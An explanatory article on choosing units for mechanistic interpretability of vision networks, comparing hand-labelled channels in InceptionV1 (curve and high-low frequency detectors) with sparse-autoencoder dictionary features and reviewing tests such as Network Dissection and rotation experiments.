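# Channels and sparse dictionary features as units for explaining vision networks

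## What a channel is and what a dictionary feature is

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs information about it, usually a class such as "Labrador retriever". Engineers choose its layout, but training sets its millions of weights, and nobody decides in advance what a particular weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, and to do this they first have to decide what counts as a part.

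A channel is a unit built into the vision network's design. Researchers have examined channels by hand and described them with labels such as "curve detector". Because many channels respond to several unrelated things, researchers turned to dictionary features, which a separate algorithm learns from the network's activity.

### From image to activation vector

Much of the work on channels concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. This network won the 2014 contest in classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It is a convolutional network, which means most of its layers apply the same small detectors at every position of the image.

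Each detector is a filter, a small block of weights. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied the first layer of InceptionV1 in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. Each filter in that layer covers a square of 7 by 7 pixels and holds 147 weights, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. It shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The result is a map with one number per filter position.

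A non-linearity follows. In InceptionV1 it is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns every negative number into zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Without some such step, two convolutional layers in a row would do nothing that a single layer could not. Leaving the spacing of positions aside, the value of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

*a*(*x*, *y*, *k*) = max(0, *b*ₖ + Σ *w*ₖ(*i*, *j*, *c*) · input(*x*+*i*, *y*+*j*, *c*)),

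where the sum runs over the filter's rows *i*, its columns *j* and the input's colours *c*. The finished map is a channel. If a filter has positive weights down the middle and negative ones on either side, its channel is high wherever the image has a bright vertical line and zero over plain wall.

The next layer takes these maps as input, with channels in place of colours. The weights linking an earlier channel to a later one therefore form a small grid, such as 5 by 5. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read such grids directly in *Zoom In*. Activity at a given position in the earlier channel excites the later channel if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Higher layers draw on larger areas of the image, and their channels can respond to whole objects.

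*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with image position along two axes and channel along the third. A slice at one channel is that channel's map, and a column at one position is the activation vector, the list of all channel values there. A layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid produces 196 activation vectors per image, or just over 100,000 numbers. To get a fair sample of what a layer does, Dey and colleagues ran a million ImageNet images through the network and kept one vector from each. They chose the positions at random because vectors from the centre would over-represent the subjects that photographers place there.

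*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses "neuron" to mean a single cell of the cube, which is one channel at one position. The later InceptionV1 papers use it to mean a whole channel, as do most comparisons with dictionary features.

### What changes in a vision transformer

Many newer vision networks are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors form the residual stream, and each block computes an update from them and adds it back in. Attention blocks move information between patches. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) work on each patch separately. In an MLP block, one matrix expands the patch's vector into a longer list of hidden values, a non-linearity acts on each value, and a second matrix brings the list back to the original length.

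The hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers are the nearest thing it has to channels. Each neuron has one value per patch and passes through the non-linearity on its own, as a channel passes through the ReLU. The coordinates of the residual stream do not pass through a non-linearity individually. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) uses single units from the feed-forward layers to steer models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

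Dictionary methods can work on any of these vectors. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most vision dictionaries are trained on one summary vector per image. They train theirs on patch vectors instead, so that they can say where in the image a feature is active.

### Directions, and two ways of choosing them

A direction is a weighted combination of channels. The dot product *h* · *v* measures how strongly an activation vector *h* points along a direction *v*. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a layer with three channels, the activation vector (2, 0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a dot product of 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. With the direction (1, 0, 0), the dot product is also 2, which is the value of the first channel. A channel is a direction with a single non-zero weight, which is why Olah and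 colleagues call it a basis direction.

How far a direction is from being a channel is a matter of degree, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, put a number on it. For a direction *d* over *p* channels, with no negative weights, they compute

(√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁ / ‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1),

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖*d*‖₂ the length of the vector. The score is 1 for a single channel and 0 for an even mixture of all of them. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gets about 0.45.

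Mixtures of channels can be more informative than single channels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares channels to the letters of the alphabet, which are enough to write English but reveal less than words do about what English can express. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined a channel for black-and-white images with one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. A layer has infinitely many such mixtures, or directions, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to study.

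A dictionary is a set of directions that an algorithm has learned so that any activation vector of the layer can be approximated by adding together a few of them in the right amounts. It usually has more directions than the layer has channels. A dictionary feature is one of these directions together with its activation, which is the amount of that direction used to approximate a given vector.

Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a paper mainly about language models, that the architecture fixes the neurons, while researchers learn the features and choose how many there will be. This freedom is useful if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a layer stores more concepts than it has channels by letting their directions overlap. Researchers hope that a dictionary can recover these concepts one by one. The learned features have no agreed name. Researchers call them "latents",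 "atoms" or "concepts", and Chiaburu and colleagues also use "SAE neuron", after the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common dictionary method.

### Two tools for reading a unit

A direction, learned or not, is only a list of weights. Researchers use two basic tools to find out what it responds to, and both work equally well on channels and dictionary features.

The simpler method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record how active the unit is on each, and look at those with the highest scores, called top-activating images. A unit has a value at every position in an image, so the researcher needs a rule for combining these values into one score per image. Chiaburu and colleagues average over patches. Colin and colleagues took the 2,500 images from ImageNet's validation set that activated each channel most and the 400 that activated it least, then showed people nine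 drawn at random from the top 150 beside nine from the bottom 20.

Real photographs show how a unit behaves on the kind of input the network was built for, including images further down the ranking that activate the unit only moderately. But different things often appear together in photographs. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, the images alone don't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. In transformers, attention has also already moved information between patches, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the one that shows the thing it responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) cautions that top-activating images may fail for features that are not tied to a place in the image.

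Feature visualization generates an image that activates a unit, rather than searching for one. Starting from random noise, the researcher computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps for most of its examples. The target can be a channel at one position, the same channel across the whole image, or any other direction *v*, in which case the procedure raises *h* · *v*. Everything in the final image is there because it made the unit more active, a causal link that photographs lack.

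Optimizing an image to excite a unit, without any constraints, produces high-frequency static that excites the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. *Feature Visualization* removes most of this static by changing how the pixels are encoded and by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures. The strongest use a second network trained on real images, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit under study.

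Comparing synthetic images with photographs can correct a mistaken reading of either. A synthetic image generated for one InceptionV1 channel showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and optimised them to differ, some had no eyes, and what they shared was mostly fur. The photographs supported this reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. If only one tool is available, photographs are probably the better choice for human readers, because Colin and colleagues report that Borowski and co-workers found natural images more helpful than synthetic ones when they tested people on InceptionV1 in 2021.

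### The label is a separate matter

Neither a channel nor a dictionary feature comes with a description, so someone has to look at the pictures and write a label such as "curve detector" or "dog fur". These labels lose detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions several floppy-ear detectors in InceptionV1 that seem to differ in the droop and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, but a single label would cover them all. Dey and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since people most readily notice the change they already expect.

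Labelling can also be automated. Chiaburu and colleagues cut images into a grid, have one model caption each cell, and give a language model the captions from five top-activating images along with the feature's activation in every cell. The language model proposes what the cells have in common. The same language model or a second one then uses that explanation to predict activations on five other top images and five random ones. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the researchers instead give the network a blank white image and artificially activate the feature. A language model connected to the network then describes what the image seems to show.

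The same feature can end up with two different labels, and a poor label may be due to the labeller. A comparison between channels and dictionary features is fair only if both are labelled in the same way.

### Five tests for a unit

Disagreements about units often turn out to be disagreements about standards. Five are in common use:

1. People can read the unit.
2. The set of units covers what the layer does.
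3. Changing a unit changes the output as its description predicts.
4. Another researcher would find the same unit.
5. Finding it costs little.

Readability is harder to measure than it sounds. Colin and colleagues count a unit as readable if people can spot what its top-activating images have in common and recognise it in a new image. Many studies use proxies instead of testing people, such as how few features are active at once or how little the learned directions overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these measures and found that they did not correlate with one another or with the automatic label score. Zhang and Wang raise a different problem, which is that an explanation with a thousand features active on one image would be unusable even if each feature were clear.

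The channel values at a position together are the activation vector, so channels cover it completely. A dictionary reconstructs that vector only approximately, and whatever it misses goes unexplained. But a channel that nobody can interpret doesn't contribute to an explanation either, so complete coverage may be less useful than it sounds.

The causal test is stricter than readability. Suppose a unit is labeled "floppy ears". Setting it to zero should lower the "Labrador retriever" score on a photograph of a Labrador but barely change the "teapot" score on a photograph of a teapot. Olah and colleagues hold weights to the same standard, arguing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. A readable unit can fail this test, so *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that coherent top-activating images may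 not establish that a unit influences the network's later computation.

Anyone who downloads a trained network gets the same channels in the same order, but dictionary features depend on choices made while learning them. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* gives this as a reason for preferring single neurons, since SAE results vary with the exact dataset. Finding the same unit again is harder in a new network trained from scratch. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in four different architectures, but they describe their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

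An SAE must be trained on a large amount of data before it has any features to inspect. Channels need no such training data, but InceptionV1 has around 10,000 of them, by the count in Distill's Circuits thread (2020). Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret one direction by hand in the first two layers. At that pace, going through every channel in InceptionV1 once would take about 330 hours, and the deeper layers are harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues estimate that they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

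No set of units is likely to do best on all five tests, and part of the dispute is over which test should count most. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, require units to be unique, complete and indivisible. Working with language models, they conclude that neither neurons nor SAE features meet this standard, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes an extreme case, a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. Such a record is causal and can be checked, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the network.

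*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) illustrated how the choice of units depends on their purpose. It fitted groups of channels and positions to a single image, and the same layer can yield three different sets of groups for that image, depending on what they are meant to show. Groups meant to show what the network detected should reproduce the activations. Groups meant to show what would change its behaviour should reproduce the gradient, which is how the output responds to small changes in each activation. Groups meant to show what caused the present output should reproduce each activation's estimated contribution to it.

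## How researchers gave InceptionV1's channels roles by hand

In 2020 and 2021, a group led by researchers at OpenAI set out to explain InceptionV1 one channel at a time. They published this work, called the Circuits project, as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. They wanted to know whether people could reverse-engineer a trained network the way programmers reverse-engineer a compiled program. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights to the program's instructions and the channels to its variables. Instructions make little sense until someone knows what the variables stand for, so the researchers had to describe the channels before they could interpret the weights.

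### From pictures to a family

For a typical channel, the researchers looked at what excites it, how the previous layer feeds it and how the next layer uses it. They then grouped it with similar channels. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covers all of these steps for some channels nobody had expected to find, which are in mixed3a, the network's fourth layer.

The researchers started with feature visualization. The synthetic images for channel 136 of this layer, written mixed3a:136, had a fine, busy texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. When the researchers generated a batch of images optimised to differ from one another, all of them had this contrast. If a very different pattern activated the channel just as strongly, it would probably have appeared in the batch.

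The researchers next looked at the crops of ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most strongly. These often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the latticework of a microphone. The researchers concluded that the channel responds to the change in texture, whether or not an object ends there. The sharp objects alone would also have fit a detector for the edges of objects, but the channel also responded to the text of a watermark and to an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen. The researchers called it a high-low frequency detector, after spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image.

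Third, the researchers read the weights from the previous layer. Each channel in mixed3a can receive input from 192 channels, too many to study at once, so they looked at the largest weights first. They placed each input channel's feature visualization beside its grid of weights as a label. Most of the strong inputs fell into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Fine-texture channels excited the detector on one side of the area it covers and inhibited it on the other, while coarse-texture channels did the opposite. The same two groups fed every detector of this kind, but the pattern of weights was rotated to a different angle for each detector.

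Researchers sorting channels by hand may see two distinct groups because they hope to find them. To check, the researchers factorised the weights, approximating the whole table of numbers by combining a few patterns. This gave two weighted combinations of channels. On synthetic textures, one combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, largely regardless of the texture's angle.

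The fourth step was to find which channels in the next layer use the detector. Of the twenty channels in mixed3b with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of them, mixed3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries. Detectors for a change of texture across a vertical line excite it, whichever side has the finer texture. Checking how the next layer uses a channel can also correct the channel's label. Some channels in mixed3a look like triangle detectors, but the next layer often seems to use them just to detect several edges at once.

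Finally, the researchers assigned the channel to a family, a group of channels in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Fifteen channels in mixed3a are high-low frequency detectors, and their preferred angles span the full circle. Once researchers understand one member of such a family, they can largely explain the others as rotated versions of it. The researchers also found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Finding them in four networks is better evidence of recurrence than finding them in one, though it concerns only one kind of channel.

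### The first 1,056 channels

The researchers sorted all the channels in the first five layers into families. They compared this work to Mendeleev's arrangement of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone had a theory to explain it. The table gives the size of each layer and some of its families.

| Layer | Channels | Some of its families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors (most of the layer) |
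| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (15 channels, about 6%), early curves, black-and-white detectors, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curve detectors (10 channels, about 2%), object boundaries, fur, spirals, early head detectors |

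A Gabor filter has weights in alternating positive and negative stripes, so its channel responds to an edge at a particular angle and position. These filters appear in the first layer of every vision network the researchers examined, but they are unusually messy in InceptionV1. The researchers suspected that the training signal reached the early layers poorly, since the network predates techniques that made deep networks easier to train.

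Hand labels sometimes differed from automatic ones. Network Dissection, an automatic labelling method, matched one channel in mixed3b most closely with cats, while the researchers judged that it responded to whiskers pointing left.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

A complex Gabor responds to an edge at a given angle, but is much less sensitive than a Gabor filter to the edge's exact position and to which side is dark.

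Take a Gabor filter in conv2d0 that gives a raw value *r* for some patch of an image. Let *r* be positive if the patch is light on the left and dark on the right, and negative if the two sides are swapped. After the ReLU, the channel's value is max(0, *r*), so it is zero for every edge of the second kind. But Gabor filters in InceptionV1 almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and the partner's channel has the value max(0, −*r*). If a channel in conv2d1 gives both of them a weight of 1, and we ignore its bias, its value is

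max(0, *r*) + max(0, −*r*) = |*r*|.

An edge with *r* = 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3. The same edge with its light and dark sides swapped has *r* = −3 and gives 0 + 3 = 3. The trained channels also take input from several other Gabor filters at similar angles, which makes them more tolerant of small shifts. Filters in conv2d1 cover a single position, so only one weight links each pair of channels, with no spatial pattern to read.

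Spatial patterns appear in the next layer, conv2d2, where each filter covers a 3 by 3 square of positions. The network combines edge segments into lines if they lie in a row, and into tiny curves if they bend. It builds larger curves from smaller ones in the same way. Olah and colleagues examined the weights from an early curve detector to a more developed one at the same angle and found that the positive weights lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, a small curve running in the right direction excites the later channel, while small curves that bend the opposite way inhibit it at every point.

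A complex Gabor responds to either of two opposite cases, and Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement much higher in the network. Over three layers, separate channels respond to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Later channels respond to a head facing either way. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah reported that when the researchers removed the channel for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

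Other circuits work mainly by inhibition. Nearly all the large weights into a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative and come from channels that respond to colour. Any colour lowers the detector's value, so it computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). In the next layer, mixed3b:208 combines several of these detectors to detect a colourless centre.

To see this last pattern, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of successive layers. The products, which they call expanded weights, estimate how one channel affects another two layers later. These estimates can mislead because they leave out the ReLUs in between. For example, the boundary detector mixed3b:345 responds to a change from fine to coarse texture and also to the reverse, so a fine-texture channel two layers earlier excites it by one route and inhibits it by another. In the expanded weights these effects cancel,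 and the earlier channel appears to have no influence. Even the grids of weights that lead directly into the curve detectors are products of this kind, because InceptionV1 first passes its channels through a narrow layer.

### The curve detectors

The researchers tested the ten curve detectors in mixed3b more thoroughly than any other family in the catalogue. Each of these channels responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular angle. The researchers chose them because other scientists disagreed about whether channels have meaningful roles. Most accepted that the first layer has edge detectors, but many doubted that any channels detect ears or faces, and curve detectors fall between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the channels that detect them are close enough to the input image for a person to trace every step of the computation.

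Calling a channel a curve detector involves four claims. Curves themselves excite it, rather than something that tends to appear with them. It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. It has no second, unrelated role. It and the rest of its family together cover curves at every angle.

Feature visualization supports the first claim, since it produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from one another. Photographs were more ambiguous, because many of those that most strongly activated mixed3b:379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers calculated how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to mixed3b:379's value on a given photograph by multiplying that channel's activation by its weight. They then generated images from these contributions, and the images showed curves.

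To test the claim that channel mixed3b:379 has only one role, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly each had excited the channel. The photographs covered the whole range of activation, including some that barely excited the channel and some that inhibited it. The groups were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. They separated cleanly by activation, and curves at the right angle excited the channel most.

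This result needs some care because the channel is active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate how much it adds to the channel's average output. By this measure, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find faint curves in many photographs that the labeller had put in the "no curve" group. Even so, 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and the labeller had also helped propose the hypothesis.

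The researchers also tested angle by rotating photographs that excited one curve detector. Its response gradually faded and the next detector's rose, which is what should happen if the detectors are rotated copies of one another. Channels that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill the gaps in the detectors' coverage of angles.

Photographs come without measurements of angle or radius, so the researchers also drew their own curves. The best of these simple drawings excited a detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The detectors responded less to sharp corners, but the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. A corner can resemble a curve, so this pattern fits the label "curve detector" better than an equal response to any bent line would.

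The drawings also revealed behaviour that the label doesn't describe. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. The researchers proposed several explanations for this response but had no clear favourite.

### Building curve detectors from scratch

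In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) went further and built their own version of the circuit. In their account of the trained circuit, Gabor filters combine into rough line segments, which combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At every step, a channel has positive weights along the shape it detects. Every family contains rotated copies of nearly the same channel, so there is about fifty times less to explain.

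The researchers implemented this account in a small Python program that set the weights of a blank network without copying any from InceptionV1. The resulting network had around 50,000 parameters and, according to Olah, hundreds of channels over five layers. The researchers then gave both networks the same drawn curves and compared the responses. The hand-written detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and angles, but matched them less closely when colours and textures varied. Another researcher later wrote that replacing the trained channels with the hand-written ones mostly recovered InceptionV1's original performance, but gave no figure.

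Writing a plausible label for a channel is much easier than building a working circuit, because the label doesn't have to explain how the channel gets its value. To rebuild the channel, the researchers had to choose every weight, and a missing or mistaken step could have made it respond to the wrong things. They also tested their descriptions of several families at once, because the last layer can work only if the earlier ones provide the right inputs.

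*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) relates this experiment to how philosophers of science say mechanisms are explained. Scientists take a mechanism apart, work out what each part does, and sometimes put the parts back together as a model. Rabiza concludes from the match that the researchers' account accurately describes how the curve circuit works.

The match alone doesn't quite justify that conclusion. The hand-written network shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but a different algorithm might produce similar responses, and only the trained weights can show which one InceptionV1 uses. The researchers had read those weights and found the arrangement they later wrote by hand, so the two pieces of evidence support each other. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the trained circuit also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.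 Drawn curves are also a poor test for a second role, because a channel that also responded to fur, for example, would still respond normally to the curves.

How much the small weights matter is an open question for hand-drawn circuits in general. Voss and colleagues suspected that these weights might hold an important part of the explanation. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises the questions of what justifies the choice of the few connections in a diagram of InceptionV1's car detector, and how closely those connections alone would reproduce the channel's activations. Its method removes connections automatically and measures how well the channel's responses are preserved.

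*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar circuit in a vision transformer, a very different kind of network. It traced a detector for the upper half of a curve back through the layers. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combined into a line detector, line detectors combined into a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves combined into the upper-half detector. This makes it less likely that the sequence is specific to InceptionV1's design.

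It is less certain whether each of the ten channels should have its own role. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the angle of a curve as one continuous quantity, with each channel covering a narrow range, and recovers all the angles with a single group of directions. On this view, the label "curve detector" is correct, but a single channel is too small a unit to explain how the network represents a curve.

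### How far the labels reached

There is much less evidence for the rest of the catalogue than for the curve detectors. The researchers described its families as ad hoc groupings that helped them communicate and divide up the work. They suspected that some families were real but considered many others merely convenient. They wrote entire articles about some channels and spent only a few minutes on others.

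The difficulty increased with depth. Many channels in mixed3b were too complex to describe as simple patterns but not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be partial detectors for animal parts but still responded to many other things. Mixed3b holds 480 of the 1,056 channels in the catalogue.

In the next layer, even a well-studied channel could be hard to name. Channel mixed4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers decided that "tilted circle in three dimensions" described it better, and used the case to show that labelling can be subjective.

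In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the five layers of the catalogue, that is around 850 understood channels there and 2,150 in later layers, or about a quarter of the channels in those later layers. These are the team's own judgements, and Olah gave no threshold for "quite well" in the talk.

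Few of those 3,000 channels can have been studied as closely as the curve detectors. The researchers expected to spend a week on that family but spent months, although they had recognised its basic role at first glance. They believed that a first glance was usually enough to find a family's main function. If they were right, most of their labels are roughly correct. But some of the remaining channels were polysemantic, meaning that they had several unrelated roles at once, so more time would not have given them a simple label.

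## Whether channel directions are special

The researchers who labelled InceptionV1 by hand assumed that its channels were the right units to label. But if a random mixture of channels is as easy to label as a single channel, then we learn little from a label like "curve detector" about how the network organises what it has learned.

### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised this objection in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), years before the Circuits project. They looked for the images with the highest value of *h* · *e*ᵢ, where *h* is the activation vector and *e*ᵢ is the direction of a single unit. Then they replaced *e*ᵢ with a random direction *v* and searched again. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower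 left. They got similar results on photographs with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They concluded that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning, and that single units are not special within it.

They judged the images by eye and looked only at the few that scored highest along each direction. As they acknowledged, this shows little about how a direction behaves on other images. The test is also easy to pass, because a trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors. The images that score highest along almost any direction will therefore probably have something in common.

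### Scoring channels against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts. These include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method scores each channel *k* in three steps:

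1. Record the channel's value at every position in every Broden image, and find the threshold *T*ₖ that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the value reaches *T*ₖ. The marked pixels form the mask *M*ₖ(*x*) for image *x*.
3. Compare the masks with *L*_c(*x*), the pixels labelled with concept *c*, by computing the intersection over union (IoU):

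IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*_c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*_c(*x*)|,

where both sums run over the images. Suppose a channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is then 3,600 pixels and the IoU is about 0.11.

Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because if the channel's masks and the concept cover equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of that area to pass. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so ten dog detectors count once.

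The formula is precise, but its labels are not always reliable. Bau and colleagues asked people to rate automatic and human labels for AlexNet channels that humans had already interpreted. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones in the last convolutional layer, and 37% and 82% in the first.

Network Dissection matched mixed3b:372, InceptionV1's detector for left-pointing whiskers, with cats, one of many doubtful matches in that layer. The method also weakly matched apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors with other concepts, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Broden has no category for shapes such as curves, and its creators deliberately merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top", so none of its labels could have described channel 372 correctly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that matching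 a listed concept is not the same as being easy for people to understand.

### What happens when the channels are mixed

Even with imperfect labels, the count can test Szegedy and colleagues' claim. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, and applied a random rotation *Q* to the activation vectors. This gave them 256 new perpendicular directions, each a mixture of the channels. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if every direction were as readable as a channel. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

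Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the count dropped in both. They also found that some mixed directions, including one for heads, had top images that looked consistent, but their masks matched the concept less well across the whole dataset. This likely explains the earlier result from Szegedy and colleagues, who had looked only at top images, where the difference is easy to miss.

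The rotation test is good evidence that channels are more readable than random directions. It doesn't show that they are the most readable directions available, because a random mixture of 256 channels is a weak baseline. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) chose directions from the data by grouping similar activation vectors. In an early layer of a ResNet50, a later convolutional network, the top images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for channels did. A dictionary also chooses its directions from the data, so the rotation test provides little evidence about how channels compare with dictionary features.

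### Why the network's axes matter

The drop is most likely due to the non-linearity. A weighted sum has no preferred directions, but the ReLU acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the values therefore changes the result, while swapping the two channels and then swapping them back would not.

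This can lead training to line concepts up with channels. If one channel carries "wheel" and another "fur", the network can cut off weak evidence for wheels without affecting fur. If each channel carries a mixture of the two, cutting off weak values in either channel affects both concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes of this kind a privileged basis, and stresses that such a basis encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

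*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation by changing the non-linearity, using activation functions designed to favour directions other than the channels. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the channels. This is strong evidence that the non-linearity determines which directions are special, although clustering alone doesn't make a direction readable.

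Channels in separately trained networks also match more closely than chance would predict. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of a small convolutional network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies matched best when compared channel by channel, and the match weakened steadily as the researchers rotated one copy's activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), which mostly assumes that networks mix their features, notes that different animal species also share many kinds of visual cell. It takes this as a sign that some prominent features may reliably get their own neurons.

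Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) also give a theoretical argument against special axes in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They argue that training a network to classify fixes its features only up to a linear transformation, so the network must represent the features, but each channel could hold any weighted mixture of them. This result rests on idealised assumptions, and the agreement between separately trained networks suggests that something limits which mixtures occur in practice.

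However, later layers can work without the original axes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above them, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. This is compatible with the argument about the ReLU, because they rotated the activations after the ReLU, and the next layer begins with a weighted sum whose weights can undo any rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) likewise concludes that the choice of axes matters but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one set of axes.

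How well concepts align with channels also depends on training. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to make training easier, clearly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization, so its channels may be easier to label than if it had used the technique.

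### What this means for vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the argument about the non-linearity applies to the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks but not to the residual stream. The network could compute the same thing in different coordinates if someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore reserves the word "neuron" for units in a privileged basis.

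*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies hidden neurons with a specific function. Vision transformers produce unusually large activation vectors on some patches, often in plain background areas. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers compared the activity of one layer's hidden neurons on these patches and on ordinary ones. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the unusual patches, and the researchers could move the large vectors to other places in the image by intervening on these neurons.

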